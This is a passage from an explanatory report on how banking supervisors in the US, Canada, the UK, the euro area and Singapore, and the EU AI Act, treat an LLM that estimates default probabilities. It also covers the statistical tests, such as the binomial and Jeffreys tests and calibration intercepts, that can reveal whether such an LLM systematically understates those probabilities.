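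One difficulty with classification is that a label such as "high risk" is not a number, and both SR 11-7 and its replacement cover only quantitative estimates. The difficulty is smaller when a bank prices loans by label, because the bank has to attach a default rate to each label, and the system as a whole then produces a probability of default (PD).

It is also unclear whether an LLM used as a classifier counts as generative. A chat model instructed to answer in one word is still generative. But engineers can also replace the part of an LLM that chooses the next token with one trained to output only the probabilities of default and repayment. The resulting model can't write a sentence, so a bank could reasonably call it non-generative AI, which the guidance covers. The same argument applies to the decision models in ProbabilityBench, which output a probability directly. The guidance could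 therefore cover one system and exclude another built from the same LLM with the same bias.

In the last design, the LLM reads a loan officer's notes and scores each company from 0 to 10 on a trait such as dependence on a single customer. A logistic regression then calculates a PD from the score and the company's debt and income. The guidance covers the regression as a traditional statistical model. Under the guidance, sound testing includes assessing the quality and relevance of a model's inputs, so a validator has good reason to examine the LLM's scores even though the LLM itself is out of scope.

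This design also changes what happens to the bias. When analysts fit a logistic regression with a constant term to past loans by the usual method, maximum likelihood, the fitted PDs satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i) = 0,$$

so the signed bias on those loans is zero. If the LLM scored every company two points too low, the constant would absorb the error. The protection lasts only while the scores behave as they did when the analysts fitted the regression. If a vendor's update lowers all the scores and a lower score means less risk, the PDs fall too, and a model within the guidance acquires a bias from a component outside it.

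A bank can change whether its final PD comes from a covered model by changing the last step. Suppose the illustrative bank knows that its LLM's PDs average 3.0% when 4.0% of borrowers default. It could raise the average to about 4.0% by passing each PD through a logistic regression with no other inputs, and the PD it lends on would then come from a covered model. Adding one percentage point to every PD would have about the same effect on the average, but no part of the system would be covered, because the agencies exclude simple arithmetic. A bank has little to gain from choosing a design to avoid coverage, though, since it faces no criticism for ignoring the guidance.

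### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework for examining how banks use AI. Federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI under an executive order, and the term doesn't imply unusual ability. The OCC notes that its April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is therefore more applicable to generative or agentic models. The framework lists credit decisions first among the uses of AI. An OCC examiner reviewing the illustrative bank's LLM would find it more useful than the April guidance.

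The framework imposes no duties on banks. The OCC wrote it as a resource for examiners and does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an LLM understates probabilities of default, the OCC would treat the result as credit risk that the LLM has made worse, and the bank should measure and control it like its other credit risk.

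Even so, the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework shows banks what examiners may consider. Banks have reason to prepare. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, five months before the OCC published the framework.

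One of the framework's sixteen components covers model risk management. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring AI. A bank may adapt how widely, how often and how independently it does this work. Relevant factors include the consequences of an error, how fast the tool changes, whether the same input can give different outputs, and whether a vendor keeps updating it.

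Frequent updates could justify testing an LLM more often than a scorecard, because last quarter's result may no longer hold. But a bank could also use them as an excuse for lighter validation, arguing that a full review would be out of date before it was finished. The component on performance monitoring is closer to what a bank needs for a signed bias. A signed bias is an error in the average, and this component covers average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm.

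The OCC bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong, not on how sophisticated the technology is. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The factors include the financial effect, the effect on customers, how easily the bank can reverse a decision, and how much the tool does without a person. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers.

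By these criteria, the illustrative LLM has a high-consequence use. It affects the price of $1 billion of loans, and if the rates are fixed, the bank can't raise them a year later when it discovers the extra defaults. A bank that used the same LLM to summarize loan files for staff would have a much stronger case for light controls.

Human oversight is a less convincing reason for a lower tier. The OCC allows a bank to consider it, so a use in which a loan officer approves each PD might get a lower tier than an automated one. The officer's review could reduce some risks, such as an LLM misreading a company's accounts. It would do little about a signed bias, because nothing in the file would show the officer that a PD of 3% should be 4%. The average PD could still be 3.0% after 2,000 approvals.

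### State supervisors, vendors and the promised request for information

The OCC's framework applies to national banks and the other institutions it supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), though most of the largest banks have national charters. In September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they review a bank's AI. State banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, so the April guidance and its exclusion of generative AI apply to them too.

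Many banks would use an LLM from an outside developer. The April guidance's section on vendor models acknowledges that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but says it is sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design and compare its outputs with outcomes. This advice would be useful to a bank with a biased commercial LLM, but footnote 3 excludes LLMs from the whole guidance, including this section.

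Guidance on third-party risk can fill some of the gap because it covers a bank's relationship with a supplier, whatever the supplier sells. On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed replacing the current version, which dates from 2023, with one that puts less emphasis on process and more on adapting controls to each relationship. Banks would remain liable for what their service providers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports. The final version will also be non-binding.

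Under either version, the illustrative bank is responsible for its lending decisions, even though the LLM's developer supplies the PDs. If an update lowers the PDs, the bank takes the resulting loan losses and has to answer to its supervisor, regardless of what it can recover from the developer under their contract.

In April 2026, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information on model risk, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". As of early December, there was no sign that they had. A request for information only collects comments from banks and the public, so it wouldn't bring LLMs into scope. The agencies would still have to issue new guidance.

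### What binds a bank that uses the biased LLM today

No US model risk guidance requires the illustrative bank to measure or correct the signed bias of its LLM. Its binding obligations come from general law, from its supervisors' power over unsafe practices, and often from its own policies. If it lends abroad, it may face stricter rules there.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, using AI doesn't change a bank's existing legal obligations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give applicants reasons for a refusal. A signed bias that is the same for every group would not by itself violate the ban on discrimination, but a bank that couldn't explain why the LLM rated an applicant as risky would have trouble giving reasons for refusing them.

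Accounting rules apply more directly to the bias. US banks have to set aside an allowance for the credit losses they expect. If the illustrative bank had based its allowance on the LLM's PDs, it would have reserved $12 million for first-year losses that came to $16 million. Its auditors can ask for evidence that the PDs are reasonable, whether or not bank supervisors classify the LLM as a model.

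The power to act against unsafe or unsound practices is harder for regulators to apply. A single $4 million shortfall at a large bank would probably not be enough. The case would be stronger if managers knew that the PDs were too low and kept using them to make loans, or if the portfolio were large compared with the bank's capital. This gives a bank a reason not to measure the bias, because measuring it creates a record that the bank knew. But a bank that never compares its LLM's PDs with actual defaults would find it hard to show that it manages its credit risk prudently.

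In practice, a bank's own policy may matter most. Many banks wrote their policies under SR 11-7, and if a policy still uses the old definition of a model, an LLM that estimates PDs is a model. Staff then have to validate it before use, and internal auditors have to check that they did. The bank could end that obligation by adopting the 2026 definition, including the exclusion of generative AI, and its policy would still be consistent with the agencies' guidance.

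## How do rules outside the United States treat an LLM?

Supervisors in Canada, the UK, the euro area and Singapore have published guidance that can cover an LLM that estimates default risk, whereas the US guidance excludes generative AI. In the UK, coverage depends on whether the bank has permission to calculate its capital with its own models. In the euro area, most of the guidance applies only if the LLM's PDs are used in that calculation. The Canadian and Singaporean guidelines cover almost any use of an LLM, but neither has taken effect yet. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties when a lender assesses individuals, but not when it lends to companies, as the bank in the running example does.

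### Which LLMs the guidance covers

Canada has the broadest definition of a model. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, defines a model in *Guideline E-23* as any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. Those results don't have to be numbers, whereas the 2017 version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to the law firm DWW's *New guidance for AI models financial sector take effect May 2027*. An LLM that labels a borrower "high risk" will therefore count as a model in Canada, as will one that writes "3%".

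Commenters on the draft asked OSFI to narrow the definition. Munipalle replied in the covering letter to *Guideline E-23* that OSFI had left it broad on purpose. Commenters also asked how OSFI's expectations for generative AI compared with those for traditional quantitative models, and OSFI answered that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. The US agencies, by contrast, excluded a technology by name.

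However, a bank doesn't have to treat every use of an LLM alike. When commenters asked about using ChatGPT to summarize documents or write marketing emails, OSFI left each institution to rate the risk of the application. A bank can leave models with negligible risk out of its inventory and exempt them from most of the controls. It could not do this with the illustrative LLM, which sets the price of $1 billion of loans, because OSFI's rating factors include the size of the portfolio and the potential financial impact.

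The new E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including branches of foreign banks. Until then, the 2017 version would probably cover the illustrative LLM at a Canadian bank, since the PD it produces is a quantitative estimate.

In the UK, whether the rules cover an LLM depends more on which bank uses it than on how the rules define a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect on 17 May 2024. Its definition of a model is close to the one in SR 11-7 but allows qualitative outputs as well as inputs, so it would cover an LLM that produces either a PD or a risk label. But the principles apply only to firms with permission to use internal models for regulatory capital. The PRA first proposed a wider scope and explained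 the change in *PS6/23* (2023).

Internal models are a bank's own models for calculating how much capital it must hold. Banks without permission to use them apply standard percentages set by regulators. If the illustrative bank were British and had permission to use internal models for mortgages, SS1/23 would also cover its LLM for company loans, even if the LLM's PDs never entered the capital calculation. This is because the principles apply to the bank's models in general. A smaller bank that used standard percentages for everything would be outside SS1/23, even if it relied heavily on the same LLM.

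The accounting firm Deloitte notes in *From Principle to Practice* that the PRA planned to clarify later how its policy would apply to banks without internal models. The PRA suggests that other firms, including UK branches of foreign banks, may find the principles "useful", according to the law firm Cadwalader's *The UK's model risk management principles for banks*. From May 2027, a US bank that used the illustrative LLM in its Toronto and London branches would have to meet OSFI's expectations in Toronto, but the PRA's principles would be optional in London.

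The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, bases its expectations for a model on how the bank uses it. Its guide to internal models (ECB, 2026) explains how it applies EU law to models that banks want to use for regulatory capital. A footnote adds that banks should have effective model risk management for all models in use, but the detailed expectations cover only the capital models. If the illustrative bank used its LLM only to set interest rates, the footnote would apply, but little else in the guide would.

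If the LLM's PDs also determined capital, the ECB's provisions on machine learning would apply. The ECB uses this term for techniques that have many parameters, can represent highly non-linear relationships or may need large amounts of data, and it notes that some are well suited to text. An LLM fits this description but a logistic regression does not, so the ECB would apply its strictest expectations to the LLM and lighter ones to the regression. The US guidance, by contrast, covers only the regression.

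The bias also matters more when the bank uses the PDs to calculate its required capital. For the illustrative portfolio, the Basel formula for corporate loans gives a capital requirement of about $99 million if every borrower has a PD of 4.0%, but only $91 million if every PD is 3.0% (assuming a loan maturity of 2.5 years and no discount for small firms). The biased LLM would reduce the bank's required capital by about $8 million, on top of understating its expected loss by $4 million.

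Singapore's guidance applies whether or not an AI tool meets the definition of a model. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The guidelines include generative AI, so they would cover the illustrative LLM whether it wrote a PD, labelled a borrower or only summarized the file.

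According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the guidelines take effect in two phases. The expectations for oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. Those for staff capability and for controls over the life of an AI system, which matter most for a biased PD, apply from 7 October 2028. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition in its November 2025 draft, so banks gained a year for the second, harder phase. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether agentic AI needs further guidance.

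### Validating a model that someone else built

All four supervisors expect some form of validation. OSFI expects the reviewers to be independent of the model's developers, but they can be the bank's own staff or an outside firm. It also expects another review when the model changes or breaches a performance threshold. SS1/23's fourth principle is independent validation, according to the software vendor KYE Protocol's *PRA SS1/23*. The ECB expects validation before first use and every year after that, possibly more often for machine learning. Under the draft Singapore guidelines, a bank would have to decide which changes are significant enough to require another validation, as Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* explains.

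The rules differ more in what a validator needs to know about a model from an outside developer. Most banks would get the illustrative LLM from such a developer, which might reveal little about the model's training data or methods.

OSFI holds a bank responsible for validating a vendor's model even when the vendor discloses little about it. Commenters asked for clarity about vendors unwilling to share enough documentation, and noted that products with proprietary methods or data are hard to validate. OSFI did not change the guideline to accommodate either concern. For proprietary products, Munipalle wrote that institutions should have controls to assess whether the vendor's product gives an appropriate response. A bank can do this without seeing inside an LLM, for example by comparing the LLM's PDs with actual defaults. That comparison could reveal the illustrative bias of −1.0 point and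 give the validator useful evidence, although OSFI would still expect the bank to obtain adequate documentation.

Vendor updates are harder to handle. Commenters asked for a grace period so that banks could validate an update after it went live, since the vendor may control the timing. OSFI refused, but it allows banks to use a model for "limited and specific applications" before validation is complete if they have an exceptions policy. Pricing a $1 billion portfolio is not a limited application, so a Canadian bank would do better to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version of the LLM until its validators have tested the next one.

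OSFI also expects a review of a third-party model to include the models that feed it. If a vendor's system put an LLM's scores into a logistic regression, a Canadian bank would have to consider both models, whereas under the US guidance it would have to consider only the regression.

For capital models, the ECB asks for much more information than vendors of commercial LLMs can normally provide. Documentation should allow a qualified outsider to replicate the model's development. For machine learning models, it should include the settings chosen before training, any random seeds and, in some cases, the order of the training data. If an outside company developed the model, the bank's contract should give supervisors full and timely access to all the information they require, including details of the model's development.

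The developer of a leading commercial LLM would be very unlikely to agree to this. An open-weight LLM, whose parameters anyone can download, would solve part of the problem, because the bank could keep the version fixed and run its own tests. But developers of open-weight LLMs often don't release the training data, so an outsider still couldn't replicate the training.

The ECB also expects banks to measure how much each input contributes to the model's predictions, both overall and individually. An LLM can write a plausible explanation of why it gave a borrower a PD of 3%, but that explanation doesn't measure how much each input contributed. Banks also have to justify a complex method by what it adds. The small open LLMs discussed earlier ranked borrowers less well than LightGBM, which is much easier to document, so a bank would struggle to justify using one.

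A bank could try to use the LLM as part of a conventional model. The ECB accepts external risk estimates as part of a bank's rating system if the bank also uses its own information and shows good knowledge of how the third party produced them. It also treats machine learning in a supporting role as less complex than machine learning at the centre of a model. A supporting role is the most plausible way for an LLM to influence capital in the euro area, but the bank would still have to explain where the LLM's scores came from.

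### Using a model with a known bias

Suppose validators in each country find that the illustrative LLM understates PD by one percentage point. None of the four supervisors automatically bans a model for such a weakness.

OSFI lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if compensating measures are in place or if those responsible for the model justify using it anyway. Its examples of such measures include narrowing the model's scope, making it more conservative and setting aside capital to cover potential losses. The illustrative bank might restrict the LLM to smaller loans or hold an extra $4 million against the expected shortfall. Allowing approval based on a justification is more worrying, because a lending unit can nearly always argue that its margins are wide enough to absorb an error. The soundness of such approvals then depends largely on whether reviewers can make the bank reject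 a poor argument.

E-23 mentions bias mainly in connection with data and unfair outcomes. Under OSFI's scheme, probabilities that are one point too low for every borrower would be a performance problem, for which the bank sets its own threshold. If that threshold is based only on how well the LLM ranks borrowers, the bias could persist without breaching it.

The fifth principle of the UK's SS1/23 covers measures to reduce model risk, which KYE Protocol lists as restrictions on use, post-model adjustments and procedures for exceptions. "Post-model adjustment" is the PRA's term for an overlay. PwC's *PRA confirms model risk principles for banks* (2023) reports that the PRA revised its proposals on these adjustments, and on vendor and AI models, before adopting the final text. If SS1/23 applied to the illustrative bank, the bank could add one point to every PD and document why.

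Euro area banks have less freedom with capital models. The ECB expects them to have guidelines for identifying known deficiencies and mitigating them according to how material they are. EU law also requires banks to add to their estimates a margin of conservatism that reflects the expected range of estimation errors. A euro area bank therefore couldn't leave the 3.0% average unadjusted in its capital calculation, though a Canadian bank might justify leaving it unadjusted.

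The ECB also describes one way that machine learning can bias PDs. Banks often use the same past loans to train a ranking method and to estimate the PD for each risk grade. If the ranking method has fitted those loans too closely, PDs can come out too low for safe-looking borrowers and too high for risky-looking ones. This is the overconfidence described earlier, which can lower the average PD. An LLM could have a similar problem if its training text included news of which companies later failed. The ECB expects banks to assess and address such effects whenever they apply a machine-learning component to its own training data. But without access to an LLM's training data, a bank can't tell how many of its borrowers are affected.

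Singapore's draft left more to the bank's judgement. It called for controls in proportion to the assessed materiality of each use of AI, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Banks would also need early warning triggers and the ability to switch a system off. For the illustrative LLM, a high materiality rating should lead to strong controls, but the bank would assign that rating itself. The final guidelines make institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), so the bank would be accountable for the LLM even though another company developed it.

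### What happens if a bank does not comply

All four texts are guidance, so no supervisor would fine a bank simply for departing from one of them. E-23 contains no penalty, and OSFI would have to rely on its general powers over banks. But the US agencies promise not to criticize banks that depart from their guidance, and OSFI makes no such promise. A Canadian examiner could therefore object to a missing validation before the bank had lost any money.

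The PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager accountable for its model risk framework, so it would know whom to question if nobody had tested the illustrative LLM. Breaching MAS's guidelines generally carries no civil or criminal penalties, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk.

The ECB has the most direct power, which comes from the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. Under that regulation, a bank needs the ECB's permission to use an internal model for capital, and the ECB can refuse if the model doesn't meet the legal requirements. In a June 2026 press release, the ECB (2026) emphasized that its guides are non-binding and create no new legal obligations.

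This check now comes later for some changes. Banks used to need approval before making any material change to an approved model, according to Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks capital risk model changes*. Since 1 October 2026 they have been able to make material changes to credit risk models shortly after submitting a complete application. One condition is that the bank's internal control function confirms that the revised model complies with the rules, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026). The ECB generally treats a switch from a traditional method to machine learning as a material change. So if a bank replaced part of an approved model with an LLM, its own staff might be the only people to look for a signed bias before the new PDs affected its capital.

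### Individual borrowers and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, can apply to lenders whether or not they use internal models for capital. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except for systems used to detect fraud. The illustrative borrowers are companies, so this category doesn't cover the LLM. It would if the bank used the LLM for personal loans, and probably also for loans to sole traders, who are legally individuals.

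Under the EU AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which is usually the developer. But a company that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of the resulting system. A bank that prompted a commercial chat model to assess consumers' creditworthiness could take on these duties itself. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance before the system goes into use, so the Act doesn't require the independent validation that bank supervisors expect.

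Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently. The provider's instructions for the system must state its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no numerical minimum and doesn't require anyone to report signed bias. A provider could declare only an AUC, which measures ranking and wouldn't show whether the system's PDs were too high or too low.

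The Act also differs from bank supervision in its aim, which is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights rather than banks' capital. An LLM whose default probabilities were too high would lead a bank to refuse loans to some consumers who could repay them, which is close to the Act's main concern. If the probabilities were too low, the bank would suffer most of the harm, although some consumers would also take on debts they couldn't afford.

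Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act originally required these duties to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A consumer lender's duties would have started in August 2026 unless the postponement became law first.

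The ECB notes that the Act could also affect models used for capital, because EU law requires banks to use the ratings behind their capital calculations in their lending decisions too. Supervisors call this requirement the use test. If a bank used one LLM-based rating for both purposes in consumer lending, it would have to satisfy both the Act and the capital rules. The illustrative bank would face only the capital rules, and only if its LLM's PDs determined capital.

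### The same LLM under each regime

| Regime | Does it cover the illustrative LLM? | Validation | Known bias | If the bank doesn't comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: E-23 | Yes | Independent, in proportion to risk | Compensate for it or justify it | Supervisory pressure; no stated penalty | 1 May 2027 |
| UK: SS1/23 | Only if the bank has permission to use internal models for capital | Independent | Restrict use or adjust the output | Supervisory pressure; a named manager is accountable | 17 May 2024 |
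| Euro area: ECB guide | In detail only if the PDs determine capital | Independent, at least yearly | Mitigate it and add a margin of conservatism | ECB can refuse permission for capital use | Already applies |
| Singapore: AI guidelines | Yes | Repeated after significant changes (draft) | Controls in proportion to materiality (draft) | May affect MAS's assessment of the bank | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
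| EU AI Act: credit provisions | No, only assessments of individuals | Provider's own assessment | "Appropriate" accuracy, with the level declared | Fines | 2 August 2026, or by 2 December 2027 if postponed |

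## Can testing against outcomes detect the bias?

Testing against outcomes can detect a bias of one percentage point with about 2,000 loans, but only if borrowers default independently of each other. A weak economy pushes many borrowers into default at once, so a bank can rarely tell from one year of results whether the LLM is biased or the year was bad. Old loan files would supply more years of results, but the LLM's training text may already include what happened to those borrowers.

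### What the US agencies expect

In the April 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that outcomes analysis may identify "persistent deviations outside of the banking organization's established performance thresholds". A bank that finds such deviations may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The guidance excludes LLMs, but a bank can adopt this standard for them. It would have to choose the test and the threshold itself.

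The agencies add that when a model relies heavily on expert judgment, outcomes analysis helps evaluate that judgment. An LLM's PD is like an expert's estimate in that a validator can't inspect a formula behind it, so its track record is the main evidence.

Advice written for generative AI is less useful here. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written at Wells Fargo, adapts SR 11-7 to these models. Its outcomes analysis covers performance metrics, replication of outputs, robustness, patterns of error, factual mistakes and offensive language. It doesn't check whether probabilities are too high or too low, because the paper concentrates on uses such as summarizing documents. For a PD, a validator has to use the tests that banks apply to scorecards.

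### Scores that hide the direction

AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, so adding one percentage point to every PD would not change it. Across the 31 datasets in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, LLM risk scores closer to 0 or 1 tended to be more accurate, even though the scores were poorly calibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) drops the sign, as noted earlier, because it uses absolute values. An analyst sorts the $n$ borrowers into $M$ bins by PD and compares the default rate $\bar{y}_m$ with the average PD $\bar{p}_m$ in each bin of $n_m$ borrowers:

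$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_m - \bar{p}_m\right|.$$

The result also depends on how the analyst draws the bins, a choice that researchers rarely justify, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the expected signed calibration error, which omits the absolute value. The choice of bins doesn't affect the result, because the weighted gaps always add up to $\bar{y} - \bar{p}$. This sum is the signed bias with its sign reversed, so it is +1.0 point for the illustrative portfolio.

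*V-ECE* (2026) proposes another fix, splitting the calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence in the outcome the model rates more likely. If every PD is below 50%, that outcome is repayment, so overconfidence means the PDs are too low.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome, is even less informative about a bias of this size. If the illustrative LLM gave every borrower a PD of either 3% or 5%, its Brier score would be 0.0385. The correct PD of 4% would improve the score only to 0.0384.

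### Tests that show the direction

The simplest check is calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average PD with the default rate. The difference is the signed bias, and a statistical test shows whether chance could explain it. The calculations below treat every PD in the illustrative portfolio as exactly 3%.

The binomial test asks how often $n$ borrowers with a true PD of $q$ would produce at least $D$ defaults. For large portfolios, a validator can use the approximation

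$$z = \frac{D - nq}{\sqrt{nq(1-q)}} = \frac{80 - 60}{\sqrt{2{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.97}} \approx 2.6.$$

If the PDs were right and defaults were independent, there would be about a 0.7% chance of 80 or more defaults. A one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the PDs at 73 or more defaults.

European supervisors use a close relative, the Jeffreys test, as ECB Banking Supervision's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) sets out. It starts from a standard assumption of near-ignorance about the true PD and updates it with the observed defaults. The p-value is the resulting probability that the true PD is no higher than the stated one:

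$$p\text{-value} = F_{\text{Beta}}\left(\text{PD};\; D + \tfrac{1}{2},\; n - D + \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $F_{\text{Beta}}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. The illustrative portfolio gives about 0.6%. The two tests gave identical results in simulations by Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, a staff paper of the European Banking Authority.

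A bank that borrows the European version of the test should also test the LLM's raw PDs, and do so in both directions. The European test is one-sided, so an LLM that overstated every PD would always pass. It also uses the final PD, including any margin of conservatism. If the illustrative bank added one percentage point to each PD, it would expect 80 defaults and pass easily, although the LLM would be as biased as before.

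Both tests work with one average PD for a group. Spiegelhalter's test uses each borrower's own PD and compares the actual Brier score with the score that correct PDs would produce on average. With the notation used earlier, it simplifies to

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - p_i)(1 - 2p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)(1-2p_i)^2}}.$$

When all PDs are equal and below 50%, the factor $1 - 2p_i$ cancels and $Z$ is again 2.6. Redefining the event as repayment leaves $Z$ unchanged, so a validator still has to state the direction of the bias in terms of a named event.

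The calibration intercept and slope also show the size and shape of the error. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives the underlying regression,

$$\text{logit}\,P(y_i = 1) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(p_i), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The analyst measures the overall level by fixing the slope $\beta$ at 1 and estimating the intercept $\alpha$. The illustrative intercept of +0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.52, which means the true average PD is probably between 3.2% and 5.0%. This range is more useful to a bank than a p-value because it shows how much money the error might cost.

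The analyst also estimates the slope $\beta$ to measure the shape. A slope below 1 means the PDs are too extreme. In the earlier example of overconfidence, where the signed bias was zero, the slope would be about 0.57.

Bank validators also use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which adds up squared gaps between predicted and observed outcomes across risk groups, so it doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues recommend against it because it has low power and its p-value shows neither the type nor the extent of the error.

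### How many borrowers a test needs

If the illustrative bank ran a pilot with only 200 files and saw the same rates, it would have 8 defaults against 6 expected, and $z$ would be 0.8. Even if the model's PDs were perfect, 8 or more defaults would occur about a quarter of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true PD of 4% when the LLM states 3%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, a bank needs

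$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97} + 0.842\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96}}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}000$$

borrowers. For a bias of half a point it needs about 7,600. A curve showing where along the range of PDs the errors lie needs more data than an average does. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without, and at a default rate of 4% it takes 5,000 borrowers to produce 200 defaults.

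Very large portfolios have the opposite problem, because a test will reject PDs over a trivial error. Casellina and colleagues describe a real group of 9,493 borrowers with a PD of 1.54% and a default rate of 1.75%. The PD failed the binomial test, so about €29 billion of loans counted as miscalibrated. A PD 0.036 percentage points higher would have passed.

A bank therefore needs a threshold for the size of the bias as well as for its statistical significance. ECB Banking Supervision classes a deficiency as major if it could change risk-weighted exposure, the figure on which capital requirements depend, by 5% to 10%, and as severe if the change could be larger. Correcting the illustrative bias would raise the Basel capital requirement by about 9%, so the bias would count as major.

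### When borrowers default together

These significance tests, and the sample sizes above, assume that one borrower's default makes another's no more likely. A recession breaks this assumption. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, used the one-factor model behind the Basel formula to allow for it. Each borrower's financial health depends on a factor $X$ that all borrowers share, such as the economy, and on a separate factor $\xi_i$. Borrower $i$ defaults if

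$$\sqrt{\rho}\,X + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_i \le \Phi^{-1}(\text{PD}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and $X$ and $\xi_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The asset correlation $\rho$ sets how much the shared factor matters. In a very large portfolio, the default rate at percentile $\alpha$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{PD}) + \sqrt{\rho}\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

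With a PD of 3% and an asset correlation of 0.1, the 95th percentile of the default rate is 7.6%, so a default rate of 4% is well within the normal range.

Tasche proposed a yellow light starting at the 95th percentile and a red light starting at the 99.9th. The table applies these thresholds to the illustrative portfolio, using the normal approximation for the first row and the large-portfolio formula for the other rows.

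| Asset correlation | Yellow from | Red from | Light at a 4.0% default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 4.2% | Yellow |
| 0.05 | 6.0% | 11.1% | Green |
| 0.10 | 7.6% | 17.0% | Green |

Correlation between defaults also makes the evidence much weaker. If defaults are independent, 80 defaults are about 23 times as likely when the true average PD is 4% as when it is 3%. At a correlation of 0.1, they are only about 1.2 times as likely, so validators who were unsure whether the LLM was biased should be almost as unsure after seeing the year's results.

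The correlation is uncertain, but it would have to be tiny for the simple test to be valid. Casellina and colleagues cite estimates of 5% to 10%. Even with a correlation of 1%, the 95th percentile is about 4.2%.

Adding borrowers doesn't make the ordinary binomial test more reliable when defaults are correlated. Casellina and colleagues simulated correct PDs of 5% with an asset correlation of 5%. The test is meant to reject only 5% of correct models, but it rejected 22% with 500 borrowers and 37% with 10,000. A larger portfolio averages out individual luck but not the economy's effect on defaults, while the test's threshold moves closer to the PD.

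The correction also matters for real models. The same researchers tested PDs for loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024. The ordinary test classified 16.7% of the exposure as having PDs that were too low. Allowing for realistic correlation between borrowers and between years reduced that share to about 3%.

According to *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, it may be reasonable to assume that defaults are independent if the PDs already reflect the state of the economy. Nobody knows how fully an LLM's PDs reflect it, and a PD estimated in January can't reflect a shock in June.

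### More years, or a comparison within one year

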